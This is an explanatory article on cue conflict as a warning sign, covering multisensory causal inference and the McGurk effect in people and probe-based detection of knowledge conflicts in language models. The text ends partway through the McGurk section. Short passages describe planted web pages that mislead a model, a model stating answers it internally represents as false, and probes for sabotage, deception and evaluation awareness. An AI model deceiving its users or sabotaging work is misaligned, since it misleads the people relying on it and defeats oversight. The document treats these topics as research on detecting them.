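# Conflict between internal cues as a warning sign in brains and neural networks

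## What cue conflict is, and the two dangers it might reveal

A cue is a piece of evidence about some fact, such as a sound, a lip movement, a retrieved document or a stored memory. Cue conflict occurs when two cues support answers that cannot both be right. This happens constantly in brains, which sometimes merge the cues, sometimes keep them apart, and sometimes react as if something has gone wrong. It also happens in artificial neural networks. AI researchers now look for traces of conflict inside these networks, hoping to detect manipulated input or output that contradicts what the model internally represents as true.

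Dubbed films are an everyday example of cue conflict, since viewers may hear Spanish while the actors' lips form English. Romero-Fresco (2020), in *The dubbing effect*, recorded the eye movements of 20 Spanish viewers during the final scene of *Casablanca*, dubbed into Spanish. When a character spoke in close-up, they spent 5% of their looking time on the mouth and 95% on the eyes. English viewers of the original spent 24% on the mouth, and the same Spanish viewers spent 23% on it in a film shot in Spanish. In silent close-ups, the two *Casablanca* groups divided their gaze similarly, which suggests that the mismatch between voice and lips caused the difference. Looking away from the mouth is useful because seeing it form a different syllable can change the syllable a listener hears (the McGurk illusion). The viewers did not know they were looking away, and many insisted that they had watched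 the mouths almost half the time, until they saw a replay of their own gaze.

A cue conflict arises in a language model, a neural network that produces text, when a document in its input contradicts what it learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives a very simple example, in which a factual question follows a passage stating that the capital of France is London. The two cues are the passage and the model's trained-in knowledge. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code-writing models, splits the prompt into a context *c* and a query *q*, and defines the trained-in knowledge of a model M as M(*q*), the answer M gives to the query alone. A knowledge conflict exists when *c* contradicts M(*q*). But M(*q*) may be only a guess, so *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) elicits each belief in two ways and takes agreement between them as a sign of how firmly the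 model holds it.

Knowledge conflict also includes disagreements that involve an image, such as when a photograph contradicts its caption. A model's memory can also contain conflicting versions of a fact if its training text did. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this "intra-memory conflict".

A contradiction in a model's input may never affect its answer. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes objective conflict, a contradiction present in the inputs and stored knowledge, from effective conflict, a contradiction that becomes active at a particular point in the model's processing. For example, if a long file gives a wrong date on page 30 and the model answers a question about page 2, the wrong date is only an objective conflict.

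### Noise, uncertainty and error

Noise is random error in a cue, and it makes cues differ even when nothing is wrong. Scheller and Nardini (2023), in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, write each cue as a draw from a normal distribution, N(*X*, σ²), where *X* is the true value and σ is the size of the noise. If two cues have independent noise, the gap between them has a spread of √(σ₁² + σ₂²). For example, if the eyes locate a barking dog with a spread of 3 degrees and the ears with a spread of 4, the gap has a spread of 5 degrees. A disagreement of 5 degrees is therefore ordinary, and both cues could come from one position. A gap of at least 20 degrees would arise by chance only about six times in 100,000, so the eyes and ears are more likely responding to two different dogs.

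Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, and it can exist without disagreement. In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) asked 100 British and American adults to imagine making choices, such as whether to buy a new medicine, based on what two bloggers told them. Half of the participants read that both bloggers said between 30% and 70% of patients improve, while the rest read that one blogger said 30% and the other said 70%. The range was the same, but participants rated the agreeing bloggers' credibility at 41 out of 100 and the disagreeing bloggers' at 24. This makes sense because when two sources contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Conflict might therefore serve as a warning where plain uncertainty would not, since it is evidence about the sources as well as the fact. In a second experiment, however, 36% of participants rated the disagreeing sources at least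 as credible as the agreeing ones.

Brain activity also differs between the two situations. Pushkarskaya, Smithson and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, scanned 32 people while they bet on card decks. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose and fell with how much was unknown about the deck, and activity in the ventral striatum with how much two reports about the deck disagreed. How much a person disliked missing information did not predict how much they disliked conflicting reports. The paper also distinguishes disagreement between sources from response conflict, in which two incompatible responses are activated at once. This happens in the Stroop task, where people must name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. Concentrating harder helps people name the ink colour, but they need more information to determine which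 of two confident sources is right.

An error is a wrong answer, and it can occur without conflict. *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* (Aston, Nardini and Beierholm, 2023) describes a pedestrian who always overestimates the time left before a car arrives. This systematic error, or bias, occurs without a second cue to contradict it. Two cues can also agree and both be wrong, as when a retrieved document and a model's training text are both out of date. The absence of conflict is therefore weak evidence of truth. Conflict can also occur without error, as it did for the *Casablanca* viewers, who followed the plot almost perfectly.

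### Layers, activations and probes

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, lay out, each layer has two blocks. An attention block brings in information from other tokens. A feed-forward block then works on each token separately, and researchers often describe it as a memory that recognises a pattern and supplies the knowledge stored with it. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

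*x*_mid = *x* + attention(*x*)

*x*_next = *x*_mid + feedforward(*x*_mid)

(The equations leave out a rescaling step.) This running sum is called the residual stream. In this picture, a claim from a document arrives mainly through attention and a remembered fact mainly through the feed-forward blocks, and both end up in the same vector. If they contradict each other, that vector is a natural place to look for a trace of the conflict.

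The numbers that a network computes while it processes an input are its activations. They change with every input, unlike the network's parameters, which training sets and which then stay fixed. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property from activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which develops probes for Google's models, credits the linear version to Alain and Bengio in 2016. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

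*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the activation vector, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant and *s* the score. A high score means "property present".

To train the probe, researchers collect labelled examples, run the model on each and save the activations from one layer. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, then chooses *w* and *b* to minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−*ys*)), where *s* is the probe's score and *y* is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. This penalty is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and it grows steadily as the score moves the wrong way. Training changes only the probe, not the language model. Researchers then judge the probe on examples that were not used to fit it.

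Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, demonstrate the procedure on Llama3-8B, a small, now old, open model. They paired questions with passages that either supported or contradicted the model's own answer, and saved the activations at the last token before the reply. They then trained a separate probe at every layer to tell the two groups apart. In the early layers, the probes did no better than guessing. Accuracy rose from around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layer 14.

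A probe's good score can mislead, because the probe will use any difference between the two groups, including accidental differences in how the researchers wrote the passages. In its own comparisons, *Accurate but Not Humble* guards against this with matched controls that keep the question and the number of passages the same but remove the conflict. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with random probes and with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens, because a trained probe that does no better than these has found nothing of interest.

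One measure of detection that recurs in this field is AUC, also written AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two conflict cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and two controls score 0.7 and 0.2. The conflict case scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. If 95 of 100 statements are honest, a lie detector that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5 because it misses every lie. Balanced accuracy measures decisions, so it needs a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) uses the threshold that maximises the hit rate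 minus the false-alarm rate, which also maximises balanced accuracy.

AUC and balanced accuracy can disagree. If all scores shift upward together on new material, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the old threshold may flag everything. Neither measure accounts for how rare malicious inputs are. If one input in 1,000 is malicious, a detector that catches 90% of those with a false-alarm rate of 5% has a high balanced accuracy of 0.925, but only about one in 57 of its alarms is real.

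### A misled model and a lying model

Suppose a model answers that the capital of France is London. It may have read a planted web page and adopted its claim, or it may represent Paris as the correct answer throughout and still say London, perhaps because its instructions favour that answer. These two failures produce the same output but need different detectors.

The planted page is a manipulated input, an input that someone has altered or planted to lead a model to a wrong or harmful output. The conflict here is between sources, since the page may contradict the model's trained-in knowledge, another document or an image. Many such conflicts arise without manipulation. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort contradictions within supplied text into six types. One is misinformation, and others come from differences in date,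 perspective or level of detail. A page may also contradict a model because the page is newer than the model's training. But if an attacker plants a claim on a subject the model knows nothing about, there may be no second cue to contradict it.

A model lies when it says something that it represents as false at the time. The conflict is then between what the model represents and what it says, and its sources may agree completely. A model that has accepted the planted page and repeats it is wrong but not lying. The same is true of a model that answers wrongly because it never learned the answer.

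The difference affects how researchers can build a detector. They can create conflicts between sources by editing a document, and they know which examples they edited. But to label a lie, they must first establish what the model represents as true, and a false answer alone does not show this. A probe for one danger may also fail to detect the other.

### Three questions about any conflict signal

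A contradiction in the input may leave no trace in the processing, and a probe is one way to check. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers trained models to carry a hidden concept. Linear probes could identify the concept from the residual stream even where translating the activations through the model's own vocabulary did not reveal it. Information can therefore be detectable by one method but not another, and detecting it does not establish that the model uses it.

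A single probability cannot distinguish conflict from ordinary uncertainty. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a light bulb. "50% likely to be on" may reflect strong evidence both ways or no evidence. The paper therefore divides each observer's belief, which totals 1, between "on", "off" and "undecided". The undecided share measures ignorance. Conflict between two observers is calculated by multiplying the beliefs they place on each pair of incompatible answers, then adding the products. If one observer assigns 0.6 to on and 0.2 to off, and another assigns 0.1 to on and 0.8 to off, their conflict is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. If the second observer instead assigns 0.3 to on, 0.2 to off and 0.5 to undecided, conflict falls to 0.18.

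Huang and colleagues computed similar scores from the activations of four models that process images and text, and tested how well each score ranked wrong answers above right ones. On questions that tend to make a model report things absent from the picture, the conflict score did better on average, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.66 for the ignorance score. On unfamiliar kinds of image, the ignorance score did better, at 0.95 against 0.89. These results fit the theory, but they don't separate the two scores cleanly. The conflict score also worked well on unfamiliar images, and in one of the four models the ignorance score did better on the first kind of question.

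People can respond to a conflict between cues without being aware of it. The dubbing viewers' eyes avoided the mouths, although the viewers could not report it. A model, by contrast, can contain a signal of conflict that outsiders can read but that shows little in its behaviour. On the questions about absent things, two of Huang and colleagues' models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, answered wrongly 27% and 31% of the time. When the researchers added a "None of the above" option and told the models to select it if unsure, Qwen2.5-VL did so in fewer than 5% of cases and InternVL2.5 in about 0.5%.

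## How the brain decides whether two signals have one cause

If the dog that a person sees is also the one barking, combining sight and sound gives a better estimate of its position than either cue alone. But if the bark came from a second dog behind a hedge, combining the cues gives a position where there is no dog. The brain has to use the same noisy cues to estimate whether the two signals came from one source or two, a process perception researchers call causal inference.

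### Combining cues from one source

Suppose that two cues, *x*₁ and *x*₂, do come from one source, and that their independent noise has spreads σ₁ and σ₂. A combined estimate gives the first cue a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and gives the second cue the rest:

*ŝ* = *w* · *x*₁ + (1 − *w*) · *x*₂

The variance of this estimate, which is the square of its spread, is

*w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂²

The best weight is the one that makes this variance smallest. Setting the slope of the expression to zero gives *w*σ₁² = (1 − *w*)σ₂², and therefore

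*w* = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each cue's weight is proportional to its reliability, defined as one over its variance. The reliabilities of the two cues sum to the reliability of the combined estimate. With the earlier spreads of 3 degrees for the eyes and 4 for the ears, the eyes get a weight of 0.64 and the ears 0.36. The combined estimate has a spread of 2.4 degrees, less than that of the eyes alone, so even the worse cue helps.

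People come close to this rule when they judge the height of a ridge by sight and touch. In a classic 2002 experiment, observers saw a ridge about 55 mm high in a mirror that hid their hand, while two motorised devices pressed on the thumb and index finger to simulate its feel. The experimenters first measured each sense alone. By touch, observers could tell which of two ridges was taller 84% of the time when the heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight, they needed a difference of only 4% when the image was clear, but 20% when the experimenters scattered its dots the most. These thresholds are proportional to the noise in each sense, so the rule predicts a visual weight of about 0.82 for the clear image and 0.15 for the noisiest one.

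The experimenters then made a ridge's seen and felt heights differ by 3 or 6 mm, and found which ridge with matching seen and felt heights appeared equally tall. The matching ridge's height was close to the seen height when the image was clear, and moved towards the felt height as visual noise increased, roughly as predicted. Observers also detected smaller height differences using both senses than using either alone. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so the brain must have set the weights during the one second each ridge was present.

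Ventriloquism, the illusion that a voice comes from a puppet's moving mouth, has the same explanation. Alais and Burr (2004), in *The ventriloquist effect results from near-optimal bimodal integration*, asked people to locate lights and sounds that appeared together, and blurred the lights by different amounts. When the light was sharp, people heard the sound as coming from the light's position. When it was severely blurred, the sound determined where people saw the light. With moderate blur, people perceived both at about the average of the two positions. The voice therefore seems to come from the puppet's mouth because eyes usually locate things more precisely than ears do.

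The formula for *w* includes the noise in each cue but not the gap between the cues. An observer who always followed it would merge a light and a sound 60 degrees apart as readily as a pair 5 degrees apart. Combining two cues as if they had one cause, however much they disagree, is called forced fusion. The spread of the combined estimate doesn't depend on the gap either, so a forced-fusion observer would be equally confident in both cases, and the result would contain no trace of the conflict. The ridge experiment could not show whether people fuse cues this way, because its seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11%.

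### Weighing one cause against two

*Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) introduced the model that most later work uses. The model assumes that, with probability *p*_common, a light and a sound come from one source, whose position *s* is drawn from a normal distribution centred straight ahead (0°) with standard deviation σ_P. Otherwise, they come from two sources, whose positions are drawn independently from that same distribution. The eyes sense the light at *x*_V, its true position plus noise with standard deviation σ_V, and the ears sense the sound at *x*_A, its true position plus noise with standard deviation σ_A.

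The observer knows only *x*_V and *x*_A and has to reason backwards. The first step is to calculate how probable this pair of readings would be under each explanation, a quantity that statisticians call the likelihood. If there is one source, both readings contain the same *s*, so they should be close together. The likelihood is

*L*₁ = exp{−[σ_P²(*x*_V − *x*_A)² + σ_A²*x*_V² + σ_V²*x*_A²] / 2*D*} / (2π√*D*)

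where *D* = σ_V²σ_A² + σ_V²σ_P² + σ_A²σ_P². The term (*x*_V − *x*_A)² makes the likelihood fall quickly as the gap grows. If there are two sources, the readings are independent, and the likelihood is the product of two normal densities:

*L*₂ = N(*x*_V; 0, σ_V² + σ_P²) × N(*x*_A; 0, σ_A² + σ_P²)

This expression has no term for the gap, because two unrelated sources have no reason to be close together.

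The second step uses Bayes' rule to combine the likelihoods with *p*_common, the observer's expectation before sensing anything (the prior). The result is the posterior probability of one cause:

*P*₁ = *p*_common*L*₁ / [*p*_common*L*₁ + (1 − *p*_common)*L*₂]

The third step estimates where the sound came from. If there is one cause, the best estimate is the reliability-weighted combination from before, with the expectation that things lie straight ahead acting as a third cue at 0°:

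*ŝ*_fused = (*x*_V/σ_V² + *x*_A/σ_A²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_A² + 1/σ_P²)

If there are two causes, the light is irrelevant to the sound and drops out:

*ŝ*_separate = (*x*_A/σ_A²) / (1/σ_A² + 1/σ_P²)

The observer doesn't know which explanation is right, so the final estimate averages the two according to their probabilities:

*ŝ*_A = *P*₁ × *ŝ*_fused + (1 − *P*₁) × *ŝ*_separate

This average has the smallest expected squared error. Forced fusion is the special case in which *p*_common is 1.

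### A worked example

Suppose the eyes have a noise of 2°, the ears have a noise of 8°, and source positions have a spread of 15°. The observer senses a light at 0° and a sound at 5°. Then *D* is 15,556, *L*₁ is about 0.00106 and *L*₂ is about 0.00059. If one cause and two causes were equally likely beforehand, the probability of one cause is 0.00106 / (0.00106 + 0.00059), or about 0.64. The fused estimate of the sound's position is 0.29° and the separate estimate is 3.89°. The observer therefore hears the sound at 0.64 × 0.29° + 0.36 × 3.89°, or about 1.6°.

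If the observer senses the sound at 25° instead, *L*₁ falls to about 0.000013, while *L*₂ stays at about 0.00021. The probability of one cause drops to about 0.06, and the observer hears the sound at 18.4°.

| Sound sensed at | Probability of one cause | Fused estimate | Separate estimate | Perceived position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.64 | 0.3° | 3.9° | 1.6° |
| 15° | 0.37 | 0.9° | 11.7° | 7.7° |
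| 25° | 0.06 | 1.4° | 19.5° | 18.4° |

The light moves the perceived sound by 2.3° in the first row, 4.0° in the second and 1.0° in the third. Under forced fusion, the shift would keep growing, to 18° in the last row. (The separate estimates fall short of the sensed positions because the observer expects sounds to come from straight ahead.)

In the model, the probability of one cause depends on how large the gap is relative to the noise. If the noise in hearing were 4° instead of 8°, noise alone would be much less likely to produce a 15° gap, and the probability of one cause would fall from 0.37 to 0.02. A brain that works this way can distinguish conflict from ordinary uncertainty, but only if it has an accurate estimate of the noise in its own senses.

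Even exact agreement between two signals is only modest evidence that they have one cause. If the observer senses both the light and the sound at 0°, the probability of one cause rises from 0.5 to only 0.67, because separate sources are often near the centre too. If the observer senses both at 20°, it rises to 0.80, because two unrelated sources would rarely both be that far to one side.

Besides averaging, *BCI Toolbox* (Zhu, Beierholm and Shams, 2024), a software package for fitting the model, includes two other ways to use the probability. Under model selection, the observer commits to the more probable explanation and would hear the sound sensed at 5° as coming from 0.3°. Under probability matching, the observer chooses an explanation at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and would hear that sound at 0.3° on 64% of occasions and at 3.9° on the rest. Averaging never commits to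 either explanation, so it can produce a percept that would be wrong under both.

### Does the model describe people?

To test the model, Körding and colleagues presented 19 students with a flash and a burst of noise, each lasting 35 milliseconds, at any of five positions between 10° left and 10° right of centre. The students pressed one button for where they saw the flash and another for where they heard the noise. Their two answers often differed, which forced fusion cannot explain. With four adjustable numbers, the model accounted for 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies, compared with 56% for forced fusion. When fitted to half of the data and tested on the other half, the model accounted for 96%.

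A model in which the senses never influence each other also did worse than causal inference, but by much less than forced fusion did, because the students mostly treated the signals as separate. Their fitted *p*_common was only 0.28. Using that value in the worked example would lower the probability that the sound at 5° shares a cause with the light from 0.64 to 0.41.

The model also predicts whether people will say the signals had one cause. Körding and colleagues tested this against data from an earlier experiment, in which people made that judgment and pointed to the sound. The further apart the signals were, the less often people reported one cause, and the model accounted for 72% of the variance in these reports. When people reported one cause, they pointed close to the light, as expected. Surprisingly, when they reported two, they pointed to the far side of the sound, away from the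 light.

This apparent repulsion arises because the trials are sorted by whether people report one cause or two. Suppose the sound is straight ahead and the light is 5° to the right. On some trials, noise makes the ears sense the sound too far right, near the light, and people report one cause. On most of the remaining trials, noise has shifted the sensed position to the left. The average sensed position on those remaining trials is therefore left of the true one, even though the light doesn't repel the sound. The model accounted for 87% of the variance in these shifts.

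The same mechanism produces false alarms. Even when a light and a sound come from the same position, the observer occasionally hears the sound 10° away and reports two causes. Noisy senses make some of these errors unavoidable. Raising *p*_common makes them rarer, but it also makes the observer merge more signals that have separate causes.

### Separate, fused and averaged estimates in the brain

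The model requires four estimates at once: the light's position judged alone, the sound's position judged alone, the position of a shared source, and the final average. In *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Rohe and Noppeney (2015) looked for each estimate using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Five participants saw a cloud of dots and heard a burst of noise, each at one of four positions between 10° left and 10° right. The dots were either tightly clustered or widely scattered, and participants reported either the cloud's position or the sound's, giving 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 conditions.

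The researchers fitted the causal inference model to each participant's answers and used it to calculate the four estimates for every condition. They then trained a decoder to predict each estimate from the activity pattern in each brain region, and took the estimate it predicted best as the region's main content. Early visual and auditory areas mainly carried the separate estimate for their own sense. The posterior part of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the top and back of the brain, mainly carried the fused estimate. Only the anterior part mainly carried the final average, which accounts for how likely the signals are to share a cause.

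The brain therefore seems to keep the separate signals even after merging them. It can recover from a mistaken merger because early areas still hold the evidence against it. But the regions differed only in degree, and none carried only one estimate. Participants also knew in advance which sense they would report, so attention may have contributed to the differences. The sample was also small, with five people who each completed many trials.

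In *To integrate or not to integrate*, Aller and Noppeney (2019) studied the order in which the estimates appear. They gave 13 participants a very similar task and recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG), which shows timing much more precisely than functional MRI. For about the first 100 milliseconds after the signals appeared, the activity mainly matched the position of the light alone. From about 100 to 200 milliseconds, it matched the fused estimate, however far apart the light and sound were. The causal inference estimate then became steadily more prominent and dominated from about 350 to 500 milliseconds. The balance between sight and sound in the brain activity also best matched the balance in participants' answers at around 350 milliseconds (correlation 0.72).

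This evidence suggests that the brain fuses the signals first and then checks whether they share a cause. The early dominance of vision is less certain, because the visual cortex is laid out like a map of the visual field, which makes visual position easier to detect in scalp recordings. In this experiment, the causal inference model explained 86% of the variance in participants' answers, barely more than the 85% explained by the complete independence model. The forced fusion model explained only 46%. A formal comparison still favoured causal inference, and the clearest evidence for it was that the sound and light influenced each other more when they were close together.

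The pattern also extends from position to counting. Rohe, Ehlis and Noppeney (2019), in *The neural dynamics of hierarchical Bayesian causal inference in multisensory perception*, presented 23 people with one to four flashes and one to four beeps, and asked them to count one or the other. The beeps strongly affected how many flashes people reported, while the flashes barely affected how many beeps they reported. This reverses the usual direction of influence in ventriloquism, because hearing is more reliable than vision for timing. When the numbers differed by two or more, the senses influenced each other less. Brain activity again reflected the separate and fused counts first. The causal inference estimate emerged from about 450 milliseconds after the first flash or beep, 250 milliseconds after the last one could occur.

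In the same study, brain activity also tracked the probability of a common cause itself, not only the estimates that depend on it. It did so between 260 and 640 milliseconds, although more weakly than it tracked the counts. This is more direct evidence that the brain registers the conflict, because the probability of a common cause falls as the signals disagree more.

People's readiness to merge signals varied from moment to moment. They merged flashes and beeps more if the numbers had been similar on the previous trial. They also merged them more if, just before the first flash, the back of the brain showed weaker alpha waves (a rhythm of about 10 cycles per second) or stronger gamma waves, which are faster. The evidence for these two brain-wave effects is weak, with p-values of about 0.04. But *p*_common clearly isn't a fixed property of the brain, since its average was 0.42 in this experiment,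 0.48 in the functional MRI study and 0.15 in Aller and Noppeney's.

### Neurons that prefer a mismatch

In macaques, neurons in the medial superior temporal area respond both to the visual motion an animal sees as it moves and to signals from the vestibular system, the balance organs of the inner ear. Congruent neurons respond most when both senses indicate the same direction, while opposite neurons respond most when the senses indicate opposite directions, such as left according to the eyes and right according to the inner ear. Opposite neurons long puzzled researchers because an animal cannot move left and right at the same time.

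Wen-Hao Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019 that opposite neurons keep the information that fusion discards. In their model, congruent neurons represent the combined direction, while opposite neurons represent the difference between the cues. The brain can use both groups to recover the separate cues if merging them was a mistake.

Rideaux and colleagues came to a related conclusion in 2021 by training an artificial neural network. Their example is a passenger in a stationary train who sees the next train pull away. The eyes register motion and the inner ear does not, so the passenger must decide whether there is one cause (my train is moving) or two (my train is still and the other is moving). The researchers trained the network to estimate motion from visual and vestibular signals, in situations with one cause and with two. Congruent and opposite units developed during training without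 being built in. Both contributed to the motion estimates, and the balance of activity between them indicated whether the signals should be merged, since relatively active opposite units meant there were probably two causes.

The network's opposite neurons signal conflict directly, so it doesn't have to be inferred from a lack of agreement. This is also an early example of an artificial network developing a conflict detector because its task required one. The network shows that opposite neurons could detect conflict in the brain, but recordings from animals are needed to establish that they do.

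### Simpler rules and better measurements

A brain could detect conflict without calculating probabilities by merging two cues whenever the gap between them is below a fixed limit, such as 15°, and keeping them apart otherwise. But because the limit doesn't change with noise, the brain would mistake ordinary scatter for conflict in fog, and in clear conditions it would merge cues that almost certainly have different sources.

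In *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies*, Acerbi, Dokka and colleagues (2018) tested both rules on 11 people who saw visual motion while they physically moved in the same direction or a different one. The directions differed by up to 40°, and the visual motion had three levels of reliability. In one task, people reported whether the two directions were the same. In the other, they reported only whether their body was moving left or right, which did not require them to think about conflict.

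The same-or-different answers favoured the Bayesian rule, which had a 78% chance of being the best description of the group, against 18% for the fixed limit and 4% for a rule that ignored the gap. The left-or-right answers did not clearly separate the rules, though they slightly favoured forced fusion. When the researchers analysed all the tasks together, the fixed limit was the most probable at 79%, followed by the Bayesian rule at 13%, while forced fusion in the left-or-right task fell to 8%. The combined results are therefore fairly good evidence that people respond to conflict even when nobody asks them about it, but they do not show whether people adjust for noise when they do so.

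Showing that reliability affects people's answers is not enough to tell whether the brain uses the Bayesian rule or a fixed limit. Aller and Noppeney found that sound influenced the brain's estimate of position across wider gaps when the light was less reliable, as the Bayesian rule predicts. But Acerbi and colleagues point out that noise also changes behaviour under a fixed limit, because noisier cues fall on the wrong side of the limit more often. Distinguishing the two rules requires a detailed comparison of their predictions, and the result depends on describing the noise correctly.

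*Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* (Liu, Holland and colleagues, 2026) argues that this description is too simple. Most earlier models, including the one in the worked example, assume that noise is the same at every position and that expectations about position (the prior) follow a normal curve. Liu and colleagues had 15 people complete 3,000 trials each, locating lights, sounds or both, and judging whether a light and a sound shared a position. The researchers estimated the shapes of the noise and the prior from the data instead of choosing a formula in advance. They found that noise is lowest straight ahead, rises steeply to either side and then levels off. The prior has a sharp peak in the centre and broad tails.

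A model with these shapes fitted far better than the standard one. Choosing the right noise and prior mattered much more than choosing between averaging, selection and matching, although matching did slightly better than averaging and selection did worst. When a light accompanied a sound, hearing was about 57% noisier than it was alone, and vision about 12% noisier. This matters for forced-fusion predictions, which researchers usually calculate from measurements of each sense alone. A gap of a given size is also weaker evidence of conflict at the edge of vision than straight ahead. Liu and colleagues had to allow for recalibration as well, since their participants appeared to stretch the positions of sounds to match the wider range of the lights.

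All of these models start from the positions of the light and sound, which the experimenter supplies. A brain has to extract that information from changing light and pressure waves. The correlation detector, which researchers first proposed to explain how insects see motion, offers a way to do this. Each detector takes the brightness of one point in a scene and the loudness of the sound, and filters both so that changes stand out. One half of the detector delays the visual signal and multiplies it by the sound, and the other half delays the sound and multiplies it by the visual signal. The product of the two results measures how closely sight and sound rise and fall together, and their difference shows which came first.

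A large grid of these detectors can take raw video and sound as input. In simulations of 69 experiments on humans, monkeys and rats, its output had an average correlation above 0.97 with real behaviour. On the flash-and-noise data from Körding and colleagues, its correlation was 0.99, compared with 0.97 for the causal inference model, and it had fewer adjustable parameters. The detectors could also predict where viewers look in a video of four people talking, because the speaker's moving mouth matches the soundtrack.

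These results weaken the case that the brain explicitly compares hypotheses about causes, since a much simpler mechanism can produce the same behaviour. But the two kinds of model can be compatible. Liu and colleagues see causal inference as describing what a good observer should calculate, and correlation detectors as describing how neurons might do so. The detectors respond to agreement in timing and position, so they can predict when a mismatched voice and face will produce the McGurk illusion, but not which syllable the listener will hear. The syllable depends on what the sounds and lip movements mean as speech, and researchers have extended the causal inference model to include this.

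## The McGurk illusion in people and in speech-recognition networks

Harry McGurk and John MacDonald discovered the McGurk illusion by accident. In the mid-1970s they were preparing an experiment on babies, and asked technicians to dub a woman's voice repeating "ba" onto film of her mouthing "ga". MacDonald (2017), in *Hearing Lips and Seeing Voices*, recalls expecting the result to seem like a badly dubbed film. Instead, the two men clearly heard a different syllable and assumed the technicians had made a mistake. McGurk then played the tape with his eyes closed and found that the soundtrack was correct.

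*Hearing lips and seeing voices* (McGurk and MacDonald, 1976) reported that 98% of adults heard "da" when a voice said "ba" while the lips formed "ga", so the conflict was not audible to them. They identified "ba" correctly from the soundtrack alone. When the researchers reversed the dubbing, so that a voice said "ga" while the lips formed "ba", most people heard both consonants, as "bagba" or "gaba", and the conflict remained audible.

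"Da" is a good compromise between a heard "ba" and a seen "ga". It sounds similar to "ba", but speakers say it with open lips, like "ga". Saying "ba" requires closing the lips, and the viewer can see that the speaker's lips stay open.

### How often people fuse the syllables

Later experiments found lower rates, starting with 64% in McGurk and MacDonald's own follow-up in 1978. Basu Mallick, Magnotti and Beauchamp (2015), in *Variability and stability in the McGurk effect*, played 12 mismatched clips to 165 students and asked them to repeat what the person said. Students reported a fused syllable 37% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for the weakest clip to 58% for the strongest. Some students never experienced the illusion and others always did. Magnotti, Lado and Beauchamp (2024), in *The noisy encoding of disparity model predicts perception of the McGurk effect*, found a wider range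 between clips among Japanese speakers, from 3% to 78%. Language seems to matter less than the choice of clip. In *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English* (2025), the average was 48% for Mandarin speakers and 44% for Americans.

Individuals are much more consistent than these ranges suggest. For a given clip, 77% of the students Basu Mallick and colleagues tested fused the syllables at most 10% or at least 90% of the time. When 40 of them returned a year later, their rates had changed by an average of only 2 percentage points.

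The rate of fusion also depends on how researchers ask the question. In a second experiment with new clips, people who typed whatever they heard reported fusion 42% of the time, while people who chose between "ba", "ga" and "da" did so 69% of the time. There is therefore no single human rate, and a fair comparison with a network needs the same clips and the same possible answers.

### Why one pairing fuses and the reverse does not

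*A Causal Inference Model Explains Perception of the McGurk Effect* (Magnotti and Beauchamp, 2017) extended the causal inference model from positions to syllables. The extended model places each syllable on a map with two axes, one for how it sounds and one for how it looks when spoken. If "ba" is at 0 and "ga" is at 1 on both axes, "da" is between them, slightly closer to "ba" in sound and slightly closer to "ga" in appearance.

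A voice provides some information about the lips, because a "ba" sound implies that they closed, and a face provides some information about the sound. This indirect information is less precise, and in the model its noise is 1.5 times as large as that of the direct information. Weighting the cues by reliability gives the voice a weight of 1 / (1 + 1/1.5²) = 0.69 on the sound axis and the face a weight of 0.31. On the appearance axis, the weights are reversed.

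If a voice says "ba" and the lips form "ga", the fused position is therefore 0.31 on the sound axis and 0.69 on the appearance axis. That is near "da", which also sounds more like "ba" than "ga" and looks more like "ga" than "ba". If the voice says "ga" and the lips form "ba", the fused position is 0.69 in sound and 0.31 in appearance. "Da" is still the closest syllable, but it is further away.

The model estimates whether there is one talker or two by comparing how probable the fused position would be if one person had spoken a syllable and if the voice and face came from people saying different syllables. For a "ba" voice with "ga" lips, the two explanations are about equally likely. For a "ga" voice with "ba" lips, two talkers are much more likely, because a single talker rarely produces anything at that position. The model then averages the fused position with the voice's position, as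 it does for lights and sounds, and picks the syllable that best matches the result.

To test the model, Magnotti and Beauchamp had 60 people watch all nine combinations of the three syllables and choose between "ba", "da" and "ga". They also tested a version of the model that always fuses.
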